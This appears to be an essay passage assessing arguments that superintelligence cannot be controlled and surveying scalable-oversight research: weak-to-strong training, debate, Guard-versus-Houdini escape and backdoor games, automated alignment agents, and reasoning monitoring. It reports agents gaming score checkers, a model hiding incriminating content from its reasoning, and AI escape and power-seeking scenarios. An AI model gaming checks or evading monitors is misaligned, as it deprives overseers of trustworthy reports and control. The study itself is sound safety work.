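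In chess, it is also unusually easy to know what a system won't do, because the rules define every legal move. Even a novice knows that the grandmaster won't move a pawn backwards. Outside games, nobody has a complete list of what a system can do. Yampolskiy argues that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe. Someone who asks for a cure for a disease may correctly predict that the system will find one, but not know whether it will harm people along the way.

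People can sometimes rule out a danger without predicting what an AI will do. Yampolskiy quotes contributors to Arbital, an online guide to AI alignment, who note that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold by ordinary chemistry. They also counter that people in the 10th century could not have contained people from the 20th, because a smarter opponent may know facts that nobody else does. Predictions about what cannot happen are most reliable in subjects that people understand well, and human psychology, which a persuasive AI would exploit, is not one of them.

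A designer of a more capable system has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will do. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff thought that inspecting the design might still let designers predict the consequences of running the system. Yampolskiy quotes them, and also concludes that people can make AI safer because they can predict some things about the systems they build. So the third step of his argument is too strong if it means that people must predict every decision the system makes. They do need to predict whether it will stay within limits and how it will respond to correction, but his proof doesn't show that they can't.

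### Whether only an equal can set limits

In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) tries to reach Yampolskiy's conclusion from definitions, without relying on explanation or prediction. Rudnick defines a superintelligence as more intelligent than every human, and solving the control problem as being able to limit in some way what a superintelligence can do. Rudnick then claims that anyone who can limit a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who solved the problem would therefore be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

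The argument depends on the premise that only an equal can limit a superintelligence. Rudnick accepts that the same premise is false for other minds. The fungus *Ophiocordyceps* is less intelligent than an ant, yet it makes an infected ant bite down on a leaf high in a tree, where the fungus grows out of the ant's body and infects others. It seems to act on the ant's muscles rather than its brain. Rudnick therefore restricts the premise to superintelligences, for which there is no known counterexample. But there is no known superintelligence either, so observation can neither support nor refute the premise.

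The premise also looks false as he words it, because "in some way" covers very weak limits. A technician who decides how much electricity a data centre receives limits what any program there can do, however clever it is, at least until the program finds another source of power. Still, the fungus should not give people much confidence. Natural selection adapted it to ants over a very long time, and a failed infection meant the loss of a fungus at most.

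### An order to disobey

Yampolskiy also tries to prove by logic alone that explicit control, under which an AI carries out orders literally, is impossible. In his example, someone orders the AI to "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it has to disobey an order, and if it disobeys, it has also failed to do what it was told, so he concludes that it is uncontrolled either way. He compares the order to the paradox "This sentence is false".

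The example shows that no machine can carry out every possible command. A new recruit or a lift couldn't carry out this one either. But if the person then says "Stop" and the machine stops, they have lost no control. Designers can also leave the order out of the commands a machine accepts, just as a steering wheel has no position that means "disobey". Yampolskiy distinguishes it from orders that nobody can fulfil, such as "draw a four-sided triangle", because following it forces the machine to disobey. But a machine could respond to both kinds of order by reporting that it cannot carry them out. In his Daily Philosophy article he infers that "full safe explicit control" is impossible. That is true if full control means obeying every conceivable order, which is more control than anyone needs.

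Delegated control is the other extreme, in which the AI decides everything. Yampolskiy considers Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. He objects that the AI would serve this much-improved humanity, whose values might be quite foreign to present humanity, so people alive today would be neither in control nor safe. This is a serious objection. He adds that an adviser with the same values as the people it advises would not be very useful, but he confuses values with knowledge. A doctor can share a patient's wish to recover and still be useful because she knows which drug works.

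Yampolskiy says little about the arrangements between these extremes. One reader of von Wendt and Ellen's summary of his paper complained that he had dealt with two extreme cases and dismissed the rest, without supporting the claim that nothing in between could work. The complaint is fair, and Yampolskiy himself describes an equilibrium in which people give up some capability in return for some control. He says such a system could be very beneficial and pose only limited risk. Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary concentrated on some of the paper's weakest parts and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. One of the most relevant of these results comes from cybernetics.

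### How much variety a controller needs

In the 1950s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby formulated the law of requisite variety. A regulator tries to keep something steady despite disturbances. Suppose there are D possible disturbances and R possible responses, and that for any one response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. The regulator then cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, for instance, it has to use at least one response for four or more disturbances, and these lead to at least four different outcomes. To produce the same outcome every time, it would need 12 responses. If V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities, the law becomes

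V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses).

Yampolskiy combines this with Conant and Ashby's theorem that any regulator which is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. He argues that people cannot model a superintelligence and so cannot regulate it. He adds that a superintelligence would need enormous variety of its own to act safely in the real world, and that limiting its outputs would take that variety away.

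Whether the law applies depends on how people count outcomes. A household fuse responds to thousands of different faults, from a damaged cable to a wet toaster, by cutting the current. This one response is enough because the householder cares only whether the wiring overheats, and it prevents that in every case. If people only distinguish acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones, different disturbances can lead to the same outcome. If the 12 disturbances fall into three groups, and each group has a response that makes the outcome acceptable, then three responses are enough. The fuse also contains no model of the toaster. Conant and Ashby's theorem describes the best and simplest regulator, and an adequate one may need much less.

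This helps people who want to prevent only a few outcomes. But unlike a toaster, which doesn't try to get round its fuse, a hostile superintelligence would search for a disturbance to which people have no good response, even if one would rarely come up by chance. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Yampolskiy said that defenders have an infinite surface to protect, while attackers need only one exploit. A few responses are therefore enough only if people have already limited what the system can try, or if it isn't trying to defeat them.

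Ashby also identified a weakness of regulators that respond only to their own errors. A simple thermostat responds to cold weather only after the room has cooled slightly. The steadier it keeps the room, the less information it gets, so a perfect one would get none and could not work. A slightly cool room does no harm, but people cannot safely rely on this method if the error is a permanent loss of control. They need an earlier signal, like the one a heating system gets from an outdoor thermometer.

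Touchette and Lloyd, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, showed that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of uncertainty about that system than it could have removed without looking. If all the things a system might do are equally likely and one in a million is acceptable, narrowing them down to the acceptable ones means removing about 20 bits of uncertainty, because 2^20 is roughly a million. If half are acceptable, it means removing one bit. Designers can remove some of the uncertainty in advance by building a system that is unlikely to do unacceptable things, which leaves less for a supervisor to remove.

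### The perpetual safety machine

The fifth step, that partial control is not enough, depends on how small risks accumulate. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, allows that some types of control may be possible in certain situations but thinks partial control is probably insufficient in most cases. On the podcast he compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, calling it a "perpetual safety machine". In his view, people would have to create the most complex software ever with zero bugs on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. He said there would be no second chance after extinction, unlike after the theft of a credit card number, when the victim gets a new card.

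Yampolskiy's argument doesn't need a condition as strict as zero bugs, because most bugs are not catastrophic. Lex Fridman, the host, objected that it is a big leap from making a system do something unintended to making it hurt billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that the damage is proportionate to the system's capabilities. This is a reason to expect worse failures from more capable systems, but it doesn't make every bug catastrophic. The argument still works if there is a yearly risk of catastrophe that never goes away.

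Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1% in each year, provided none has happened before. The chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of a catastrophe in that century is about 63%, and the total risk approaches 100% as more centuries pass. Now suppose the yearly chance starts at 1% and halves every year as people learn to make the system safer. The yearly risks are then 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, so the total risk stays below 2% however many years pass.

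In general, if pₙ is the risk in year n, the chance of never having a catastrophe is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

If no year is certain to bring a catastrophe, this product stays above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. The table shows four possibilities.

| How the yearly risk changes | Chance of catastrophe within 10 years | Within 100 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
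| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Certain |
| Starts at 1% and halves every year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% divided by the number of the year (1%, 0.5%, 0.33% and so on) | 2.9% | 5.1% | Certain, but it takes about 10^30 years to reach 50% |
| Starts at 0.1% and grows by about 7% a year, doubling every decade | 1.4% | Practically certain | Certain |

In the third case, eventual failure is certain but does not matter in practice, because 10^30 years is far longer than the age of the universe. The fourth case is the most dangerous over a century, although its risk in the first ten years is the lowest of all the cases. People could therefore learn very little about which case they were in from a decade without a catastrophe.

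The comparison with perpetual motion cannot settle whether the risk would fall fast enough, because thermodynamics forbids a perpetual motion machine but no known law sets a minimum for the yearly risk from an AI. Yampolskiy does have reasons to expect the risk to persist. AI systems would keep learning, rewriting their own code and dealing with malicious people, so evidence that today's version is safe might not apply to tomorrow's. *Designing for Perpetual Control* quotes him on this and considers the possibility that, of the changes a machine could make to itself and still keep itself running, only a tiny fraction are safe. People could forbid or check such changes, but halving the risk every year would still be very hard to keep up, since after ten halvings the yearly risk would have to be about one in 100,000.

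In the 2021 interview, Yampolskiy said that a system making a billion decisions a minute is guaranteed to fail on its first day, even with a very high success rate. If 99.9% of its decisions were safe, it would still make a million unsafe ones every minute. Over a century, it would make about 5 × 10^16 decisions. To keep the total risk of catastrophe below 1%, the chance that any one decision is catastrophic would have to be no more than about 2 × 10^−19, which is far too small to measure by testing.

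This calculation treats every decision as a separate risk to humanity's future. Most decisions pose no such risk, and designers can put barriers between a bad decision and its consequences. If three independent barriers each failed once in a thousand times, only one bad decision in a billion would get past all three. But a superintelligence that set out to defeat the barriers could make them fail together, and their failure rates could then no longer be multiplied.

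Lucas Perry, the interviewer, suggested closing the gap in ability gradually, with each AI helping to align a slightly smarter one. Yampolskiy replied that more steps mean more opportunities for error. If each of 20 steps has an independent 99% chance of preserving alignment, the chance that all 20 do is about 82%. But if people can detect a failed step and repeat it, only the failures they miss accumulate.

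### Ruling out every possible design

According to von Wendt and Ellen's summary, no safe design for a superintelligence exists. Yudkowsky warned against making claims of this kind before anyone has studied the problem in the best available detail. He pointed out that they cover every possible mind, including those of humans, some of whom are nice and wish they were nicer. His warning is a good answer to anyone who infers impossibility from the failure of the methods tried so far. But it doesn't supply a safe design, and kind people are only weak evidence that one exists, because nobody knows whether a kind person would stay kind after becoming a superintelligence.

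Yampolskiy accepts that researchers could, in theory, choose a design for its safety instead of having to control whatever system they are given. Stuart Russell thought the chances of controlling a superintelligence that arrived from outer space were roughly zero, but stressed that people do not face that task. Yampolskiy doubts that researchers will use their freedom to choose the design. He observed that a leading AI conference might have 10,000 people at the main event and 100 at its safety workshop, and inferred that about 1% of researchers were concerned with safety. Assuming that this group was ten times as productive as the others, he gave it at most about a 9% chance of building the first general AI, which left about a 91% chance that people would have to deal with an "arbitrary" AI.

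This estimate is very crude. Researchers who skip a safety workshop still choose what to train a system to do and test the result, so they do not pick programs at random. The estimate is also a forecast of what developers will do, and it does not support the claim that a safe design is impossible.

### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who has also compared AI safety with making turbojets reliable, denies that a more intelligent system would want to take over. While leading AI research at Meta, he argued in a social-media post that the smartest people are not the ones who dominate others, or even the ones who most want to. He says evolution gave humans, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves a drive to dominate because they live in social hierarchies, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, have no such drive. Politicians and business leaders often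 have staff who are smarter than they are, most of whom don't want the leader's job. LeCun expects people to design AI to be like those staff.

LeCun is right that being intelligent and wanting to dominate are different things, but a system could seek power without any desire to dominate. More money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off would all help an AI assistant finish a long project. In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy says that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on instrumental goals, meaning goals useful for achieving almost anything else. That may be too strong, since designers might manage to build a system that accepts correction. But building one is the alignment problem, and LeCun assumes that designers will solve it.

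His comparison with staff also leaves out the reasons that staff have to behave. A leader can dismiss an adviser, and a court can send one to prison. Rudnick cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that people could not punish an AI in these ways for breaking a promise. It could keep copies of itself in many places, and nobody could lock it up or kill it.

People could also lose control to an AI that never tried to take it, just as LeCun's brilliant staff member could end up in charge by being good at the job. Yampolskiy quotes the manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, who predicted that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually, running society would require decisions too complex for people to make, and people would depend on the machines so heavily that turning them off "would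 amount to suicide".

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) compared the arguments that LeCun and Yampolskiy gave in separate interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast. They used several language models to divide each argument into premises and find the ones that conflicted. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether many good AIs could make catastrophic failures recoverable. They also disagree about whether the history of countermeasures to new technologies is any guide to failures that allow no recovery.

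Other guests on the podcast show a similar pattern. Across 7,477 pairs of opposing arguments about existential risk, on average 40% of the basic disagreements were about causes, 26% about forecasts and only 11% about values. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the chains of premises that the models had extracted, and both accepted 196 without reservation. The analysis doesn't show what the guests would say to each other face to face. But if LeCun and Yampolskiy differ mainly about gradual progress and recoverable failures, evidence about how AI systems improve and fail should matter more to their dispute than another proof.

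### Infants, clients and experts

Geoffrey Hinton has cited babies and their mothers as a case where the less intelligent party gets its way, since a baby's crying makes its mother get out of bed at night. He attributes this to instincts that evolution gave mothers, and he thinks developers should try to build something similar into AI.

A baby cannot understand its mother's decisions or predict most of them, so the example shows that a less able party can be safe without either ability. But the baby has very little control. It cannot stop its mother from leaving or decide whether she gets it vaccinated. It is safe because she cares about it. In Yampolskiy's terms, the baby lives under delegated control, like the passenger whose car decides to stop at a gym. The comparison also assumes a caring instinct, which developers would have to create in an AI. Natural selection took millions of years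 to produce that instinct in mothers, and some still neglect or harm their children.

Clients have more control over the experts they hire. A patient who could never perform or even follow an operation can still refuse it, get a second opinion from another surgeon, and sue if it goes wrong. The patient can do this without predicting each movement of the scalpel, but it requires other surgeons who are about as able as the first and have no reason to protect him, and courts that can make him pay damages. If only one surgeon in the world could judge the operation, the patient could still refuse it, but would have to take his word for whether it was needed. With a superintelligence, the second opinion might have to come from another AI, which could share the first one's faults or cooperate with it. The alternative is for people to judge the work themselves with better methods and tools, and researchers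 can already measure how well weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger models.

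## Experiments in which weaker supervisors oversee stronger models

Researchers can't yet test whether people could judge a superintelligence's work, because no superintelligence exists, so they test a smaller version of the problem. A weak AI model, or a person who lacks some relevant knowledge, stands in for humanity, and a more capable model stands in for the superintelligence. The researchers know the right answers but hide them from the supervisor, so they can measure how well the supervision worked. Methods that let a weaker supervisor judge or train a more capable system are called scalable oversight.

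An early experiment with human supervisors, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), gave participants difficult tasks and a chat assistant that was often unreliable. The participants did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they did without it. People can therefore get useful work out of a source they don't fully trust, at least when it isn't trying to mislead them.

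### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Developers train chat assistants largely by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, which they could hardly do for a million lines of complicated code. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the supervisor is much less capable than the model it trains. They first trained a small model on the correct answers to a task. The small model then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained a large model on those labels.

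The large model can do better than its supervisor because it already knows a lot. Suppose a child sorts photographs into sparrows and finches and gets some wrong. An ornithologist who looks through the piles will soon realise what the child was trying to do and sort the next batch better than the child could. But if the child put every brown bird with the sparrows, the ornithologist might conclude that the pile is for brown birds and copy the mistake.

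To measure which of these happens, the team also trained a copy of the large model on correct answers, which gave a ceiling for its performance. They then calculated the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor gets 60% of the questions right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is (75 − 60)/(90 − 60), or 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones. With a PGR of 1, the student in this example would still get 10% of the questions wrong. PGR measures how much performance the student loses by learning from weak labels instead of correct ones, so a high value doesn't mean the model is safe.

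On 22 sets of language questions, a GPT-4 model trained by a model at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered about half the gap. The team then also rewarded the student during training for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

The method did much worse on chess puzzles, where students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap. For a given supervisor, a stronger student recovered a smaller share, which is a bad sign for a method meant to work on ever stronger students. Training a series of gradually larger models, each on labels from the one before, helped considerably in chess but, in early tests, only slightly on the language questions.

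The third task was to predict which of several replies people would prefer in a chat. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, which in the example above would raise the score from 60% to 63%, and the series of small steps did not help. This result is the most worrying of the three, because developers use models that predict human preferences to train their assistants. The team recovered 30–40% by training further on the chat data and stopping at the best moment, but they needed the correct answers to identify that moment.

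Some students also learned their supervisor's mistakes. When the gap in ability was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Larger students copied fewer of the mistakes than smaller ones, but Burns and colleagues warned that this might not last, because a future model trained on huge amounts of human writing could be very good at predicting what a human would say, including when the human is wrong. The human-written text used to train the students also probably contained many of the tasks in some form. It would contain no examples of a superhuman skill, so a weak supervisor might find such a skill harder to bring out.

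In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a weak model criticises a strong model's answers, and the researchers use the criticism to improve the strong model. This makes supervision easier because the weak model doesn't have to solve the problem or judge the whole answer. Over successive rounds of training, the strong model improved on both reasoning and alignment tests. People often help in the same way, as when a reader who could never write a novel notices that a character's name has changed. But the weak model can only criticise faults it detects, and it could miss serious ones.

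### Judging an argument between experts

Another way to help a weak supervisor is to have two strong models debate each other. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, using questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only the question, two possible answers and what the debaters wrote. Each debater had to defend one answer for three rounds, whether or not it was correct. In a comparison called consultancy, a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, while the judge questioned it.

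Without help, human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time and AI judges 48%, about the same as guessing. Consultancy raised these figures to 78% and 54%, and debate raised them to 88% and 76%. An AI judge that could read the story was right about 92% of the time.

The researchers also made the models more persuasive, for instance by having them write up to 16 versions of an argument and picking the one most likely to convince a judge. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, which fits Yampolskiy's warning about lies tailored to the listener. But judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, because the debaters improved more at defending correct answers than wrong ones. If this also held for much stronger systems, their greater ability would help the supervisor.

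The result might not hold for superintelligent debaters, because the judges in this experiment lacked only the text of the story, which they could have understood if they had seen it. A program also checked whether each quotation appeared in the story, so the judge could tell if a debater had invented one. A judge of two superintelligences arguing about economic policy might not understand the evidence, and no program could check every claim against a definitive source.

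*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) addressed part of this problem by using judges that were weaker models than the debaters. It also added questions in mathematics, coding, logic and image interpretation. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers chose the consultant's side at random. This makes it less likely that debate works only when the judge is missing information, but consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants are arguing for something false.

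### What happens as the gap grows

These studies mostly compare methods. For control of a superintelligence, it matters more how quickly a method gets worse as the supervisor falls further behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure this by turning oversight into games between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. They rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard has rating E_G and the Houdini has rating E_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

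p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

Equally rated players each win half the time. A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins 1 time in 11, and one rated 800 points below wins about 1 in 101.

These ratings measure skill at one game, and the same increase in intelligence doesn't always improve skill by the same amount. Two superintelligences would always draw at tic-tac-toe, as would two sensible adults. Engels and colleagues therefore drew a line for each game relating skill to general ability. The line starts flat because players below some level of ability are hopeless, rises as greater ability brings greater skill, and flattens again when players can't improve further.

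The Guard's chance of winning depends heavily on the slope of the rising part. Suppose a Guard and a Houdini would be evenly matched if they were equally intelligent, but the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability. If each point of general ability adds half a point of skill at the game, the Guard is 200 points behind in skill and wins about 24% of the time. If each point adds two points of skill, the Guard is 800 points behind and wins about 1% of the time.

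Engels and colleagues used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison of chat models, as a measure of general ability. They had models play four games. In Mafia, a group of villagers tries to identify a secret opponent among them. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Guard checks a program for a fault that the Houdini has hidden in it. In Wargames, a role-playing exercise, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

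| Game | What happened as models became more capable | Estimated success of oversight when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Both sides improved, the Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judges improved, but debaters hardly changed | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Both sides improved, the Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guards improved, but Houdinis hardly changed | 9.4% |

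The 51.7% success rate in Debate is much higher than the rates in the other games, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, so the judge adds almost nothing. In the other games, a Guard that played at random would almost never win, so 10% is better than chance, though still too low to accept as protection against a dangerous system. The estimates generally fall further as the gap between supervisor and model grows.

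The percentages already assume that the Guard gets help from intermediate models. Engels and colleagues studied a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. This is the idea that Lucas Perry put to Yampolskiy, who objected that more steps mean more opportunities for error. According to their formula, he is right in some cases and wrong in others. Suppose that each point of general ability adds one point of skill on both sides, that the Guard has an advantage of A points over an equally intelligent Houdini, and that n equal steps cover a total gap of g points. The chance that every step succeeds is

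(1 + 10^((g/n − A)/400))^(−n).

The table works this out for two cases in which a single step would succeed 9% of the time.

| Number of steps | Guard has a 600-point advantage at equal ability, total gap 1,000 | Guard has no advantage at equal ability, total gap 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 41% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 62% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 58% | 0.03% |

Small steps help a great deal if an overseer can catch a fault more easily than an equally able model can hide one. Otherwise, each extra step only adds another chance for oversight to fail. Even in the favourable case, the chance of failure never falls below about 38%. The formula also treats the steps as independent, but in a real chain an early mistake could make later ones more likely.

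The exact percentages are uncertain. The 14 models had ratings between 1,103 and 1,377, so no two were 400 points apart, and the estimates extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. Engels and colleagues assumed that neither side's skill would level off, but skill did level off in a simple counting game they used to test the idea. If the Houdinis' skill levelled off, a wider gap would harm oversight less.

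The trends may also reflect the design of these games more than oversight in general. In Backdoor Code, more capable Houdinis won more often mainly because more of their altered programs worked. Their working programs were no harder to detect than those of weaker Houdinis. In Wargames, models of different abilities used much the same strategies, which may be why the stronger ones didn't win more. All the Houdinis were playing a part the researchers had given them, and one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, usually refused to play Wargames. A system with its own reasons to escape might try harder or behave quite differently. Two advanced debaters might also cooperate against the judge, which the experiment didn't allow for.

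Engels and colleagues suggest that more realistic versions of these games could be used to estimate the probability that a powerful AI escapes human control. But a Houdini always tries to win, so a 90% failure rate for the supervisors is the chance of losing control if the system is trying to escape. The overall risk also depends on how likely it is to try. Better alignment would reduce that likelihood, even if the supervisors became no better at the game.

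### AI systems that do the research

The methods that people had devised by 2023 gave poor results, but better methods might do much better. By 2026, researchers were using AI agents to look for them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the same kind of problem that Burns and colleagues had studied. The agents had to train a small model, with about four billion parameters, using only labels from an even smaller one. They came up with their own ideas, ran experiments and shared the results with each other.

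Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a test of which chat replies people prefer. In another five days, the agents recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000. This is striking because the 2023 methods had done worst at predicting people's preferences.

The agents had an advantage that the supervisor of a superintelligence would not have. They never saw the correct answers, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked to a program that checked them against those answers and returned a score. This let them keep whatever worked and drop the rest. Some agents also found ways to score well without solving the intended problem, and the researchers disqualified those entries.

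The methods' results on other problems are a better guide to their value. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the coding results worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They tested only one idea in a simple way, so it may still work, but the 97% result doesn't apply to models in general.

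In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents the broader task of reducing ten faults for which tests already exist, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Teams of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, looked for training methods that would reduce one fault at a time in a small model without making it noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

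The agents also did better than people, though the two worked under different conditions. The researchers asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, and gave them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after about six hours of work on average. But the people had to submit an idea without trying it out, while the agents could test one method after another and keep the best of roughly 150. Chen and colleagues don't consider it a direct comparison. The result shows that agents can search quickly when there is a score to improve, but it is weaker evidence about whether agents or people have better ideas.

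In most of this work, a strong model improved much weaker ones, whereas people overseeing a superintelligence would be the weaker party. In one experiment, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable and had not yet had most of its usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated check of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released.

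Sonnet 5 needed only about 2,400 examples to get that close, so a weaker model can evidently do useful alignment work on a stronger one. However, the two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on a general index of ability. Sonnet 5 also used the same automated check to choose its best attempt, so the 65% is somewhat inflated. The researchers did not test whether the improvement would survive extended further training on other tasks.

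If agents do this research for people, someone has to check that they do it honestly. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. The researchers warn that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so a more determined agent might be harder to catch.

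### Reading a model's reasoning

A supervisor who can't judge an answer may still learn something from how a model reached it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and people or other models can read it for signs of trouble. A bad plan may appear in the reasoning before the model carries it out, which could give the supervisor early warning. This only works if the model keeps writing down the parts that matter. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers signed a paper that called such monitoring valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* (2026).

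In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring a model by reading its reasoning had become harder. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the new model GPT-6 Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and had more control over what it wrote there. The news site Forkast reported that Astra scored 60.9% for this kind of control, up from 16.1% for Sol. This matters for oversight because a model with such control can leave incriminating information out of its reasoning.

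Most of OpenAI's evidence came from tests in which researchers told Astra to avoid detection. It sometimes succeeded, but that doesn't mean it would try to in ordinary use. In other tests, Astra was better than Sol at staying within its limits. When OpenAI ran it on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

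These results are compatible, because a model can become better behaved and harder to check at the same time. But when a model is harder to check, it is also harder to be sure that its behaviour has improved. If the monitors that give the warnings rely partly on a model's reasoning, less informative reasoning would also lead to fewer warnings. OpenAI sensibly concluded that people need ways of checking alignment that don't depend on reading what a model writes about itself.

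Astra also uses a design called a looped Transformer, which can pass information through the same parts of the network several times before it writes anything, so more of its work can happen without leaving text to read. Written reasoning makes oversight easier only while developers keep building models that produce it in a readable form. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes experts who were less worried about Astra than about what other companies might do next. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that others might go further even if OpenAI didn't, and urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

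### Work that nobody can grade

In all the experiments that measured success, the researchers had some way to tell good work from bad. They knew what happened in the science-fiction story, or which chat reply people had preferred. People overseeing a superintelligence would often lack such answers, which is when they would need these methods. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) likewise notes that it is hard to verify whether scalable oversight methods work on the tasks they are meant for, because people struggle to evaluate those tasks.

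One hope is that a method that works on many tasks with known answers will also work on tasks without them. Anthropic suggests that if agents found a much better way to train strong models with weak supervisors, researchers could use it to train AI systems to judge vaguer work, such as whether a research project is worth doing. This is reasonable, and success across very different subjects would be some evidence for it. But the method's result fell from 94% in mathematics to 47% in coding, and the method then showed no clear gain on a larger model, which is a reason for caution. The researchers could see these weaker results because the tasks had known answers. On a task without them, they might have continued to rely on the 97% result.

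Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could happen even if the AI systems doing the research are not trying to deceive anyone. They imagine a series of AI agents, each of which helps people to align the next. If the research found no solution, people would at least know that they had failed. But it might produce a convincing solution with a serious mistake that neither the people nor the agents notice, and people would then trust the next system when they shouldn't. Having more agents check the work might not help, because they could all miss the same mistake.

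People eventually discover many mistakes they couldn't foresee. A doctor may not know whether a new treatment works until patients have taken it for a year, and an engineer may discover a weak part only when it breaks. Both can use what they learn to do better next time, provided the failure leaves someone able to try again.

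## How airliners became reliable enough to trust

Aviation has had many failures of this kind, and people who compare AI with aircraft, LeCun among them, point out how much safer flying became afterwards. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT measured the improvement by asking how likely a passenger was to die each time they boarded a commercial flight, whether in an accident or a deliberate attack. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* (2024) gives their worldwide figures:

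| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk has halved about every ten years. At the earliest rate in the table, someone who took ten flights a year for 40 years had roughly a 1 in 900 chance of dying on one of them. At the latest rate, the chance is about 1 in 34,000. People were already flying in large numbers when the risk was 39 times the latest rate, and the industry gained much of its experience by carrying them.

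The risk varies widely between countries. In the two safer groups of countries that Barnett and Reig Torra studied, it was about 1 in 80 million in 2018–2022. In the remaining countries it was roughly 1 in 2.2 million, which is 36.5 times the risk in the safest group and close to the world average two decades earlier. Airlines everywhere can buy the same models from Boeing and Airbus, so much of this gap probably comes from training, maintenance and regulation.

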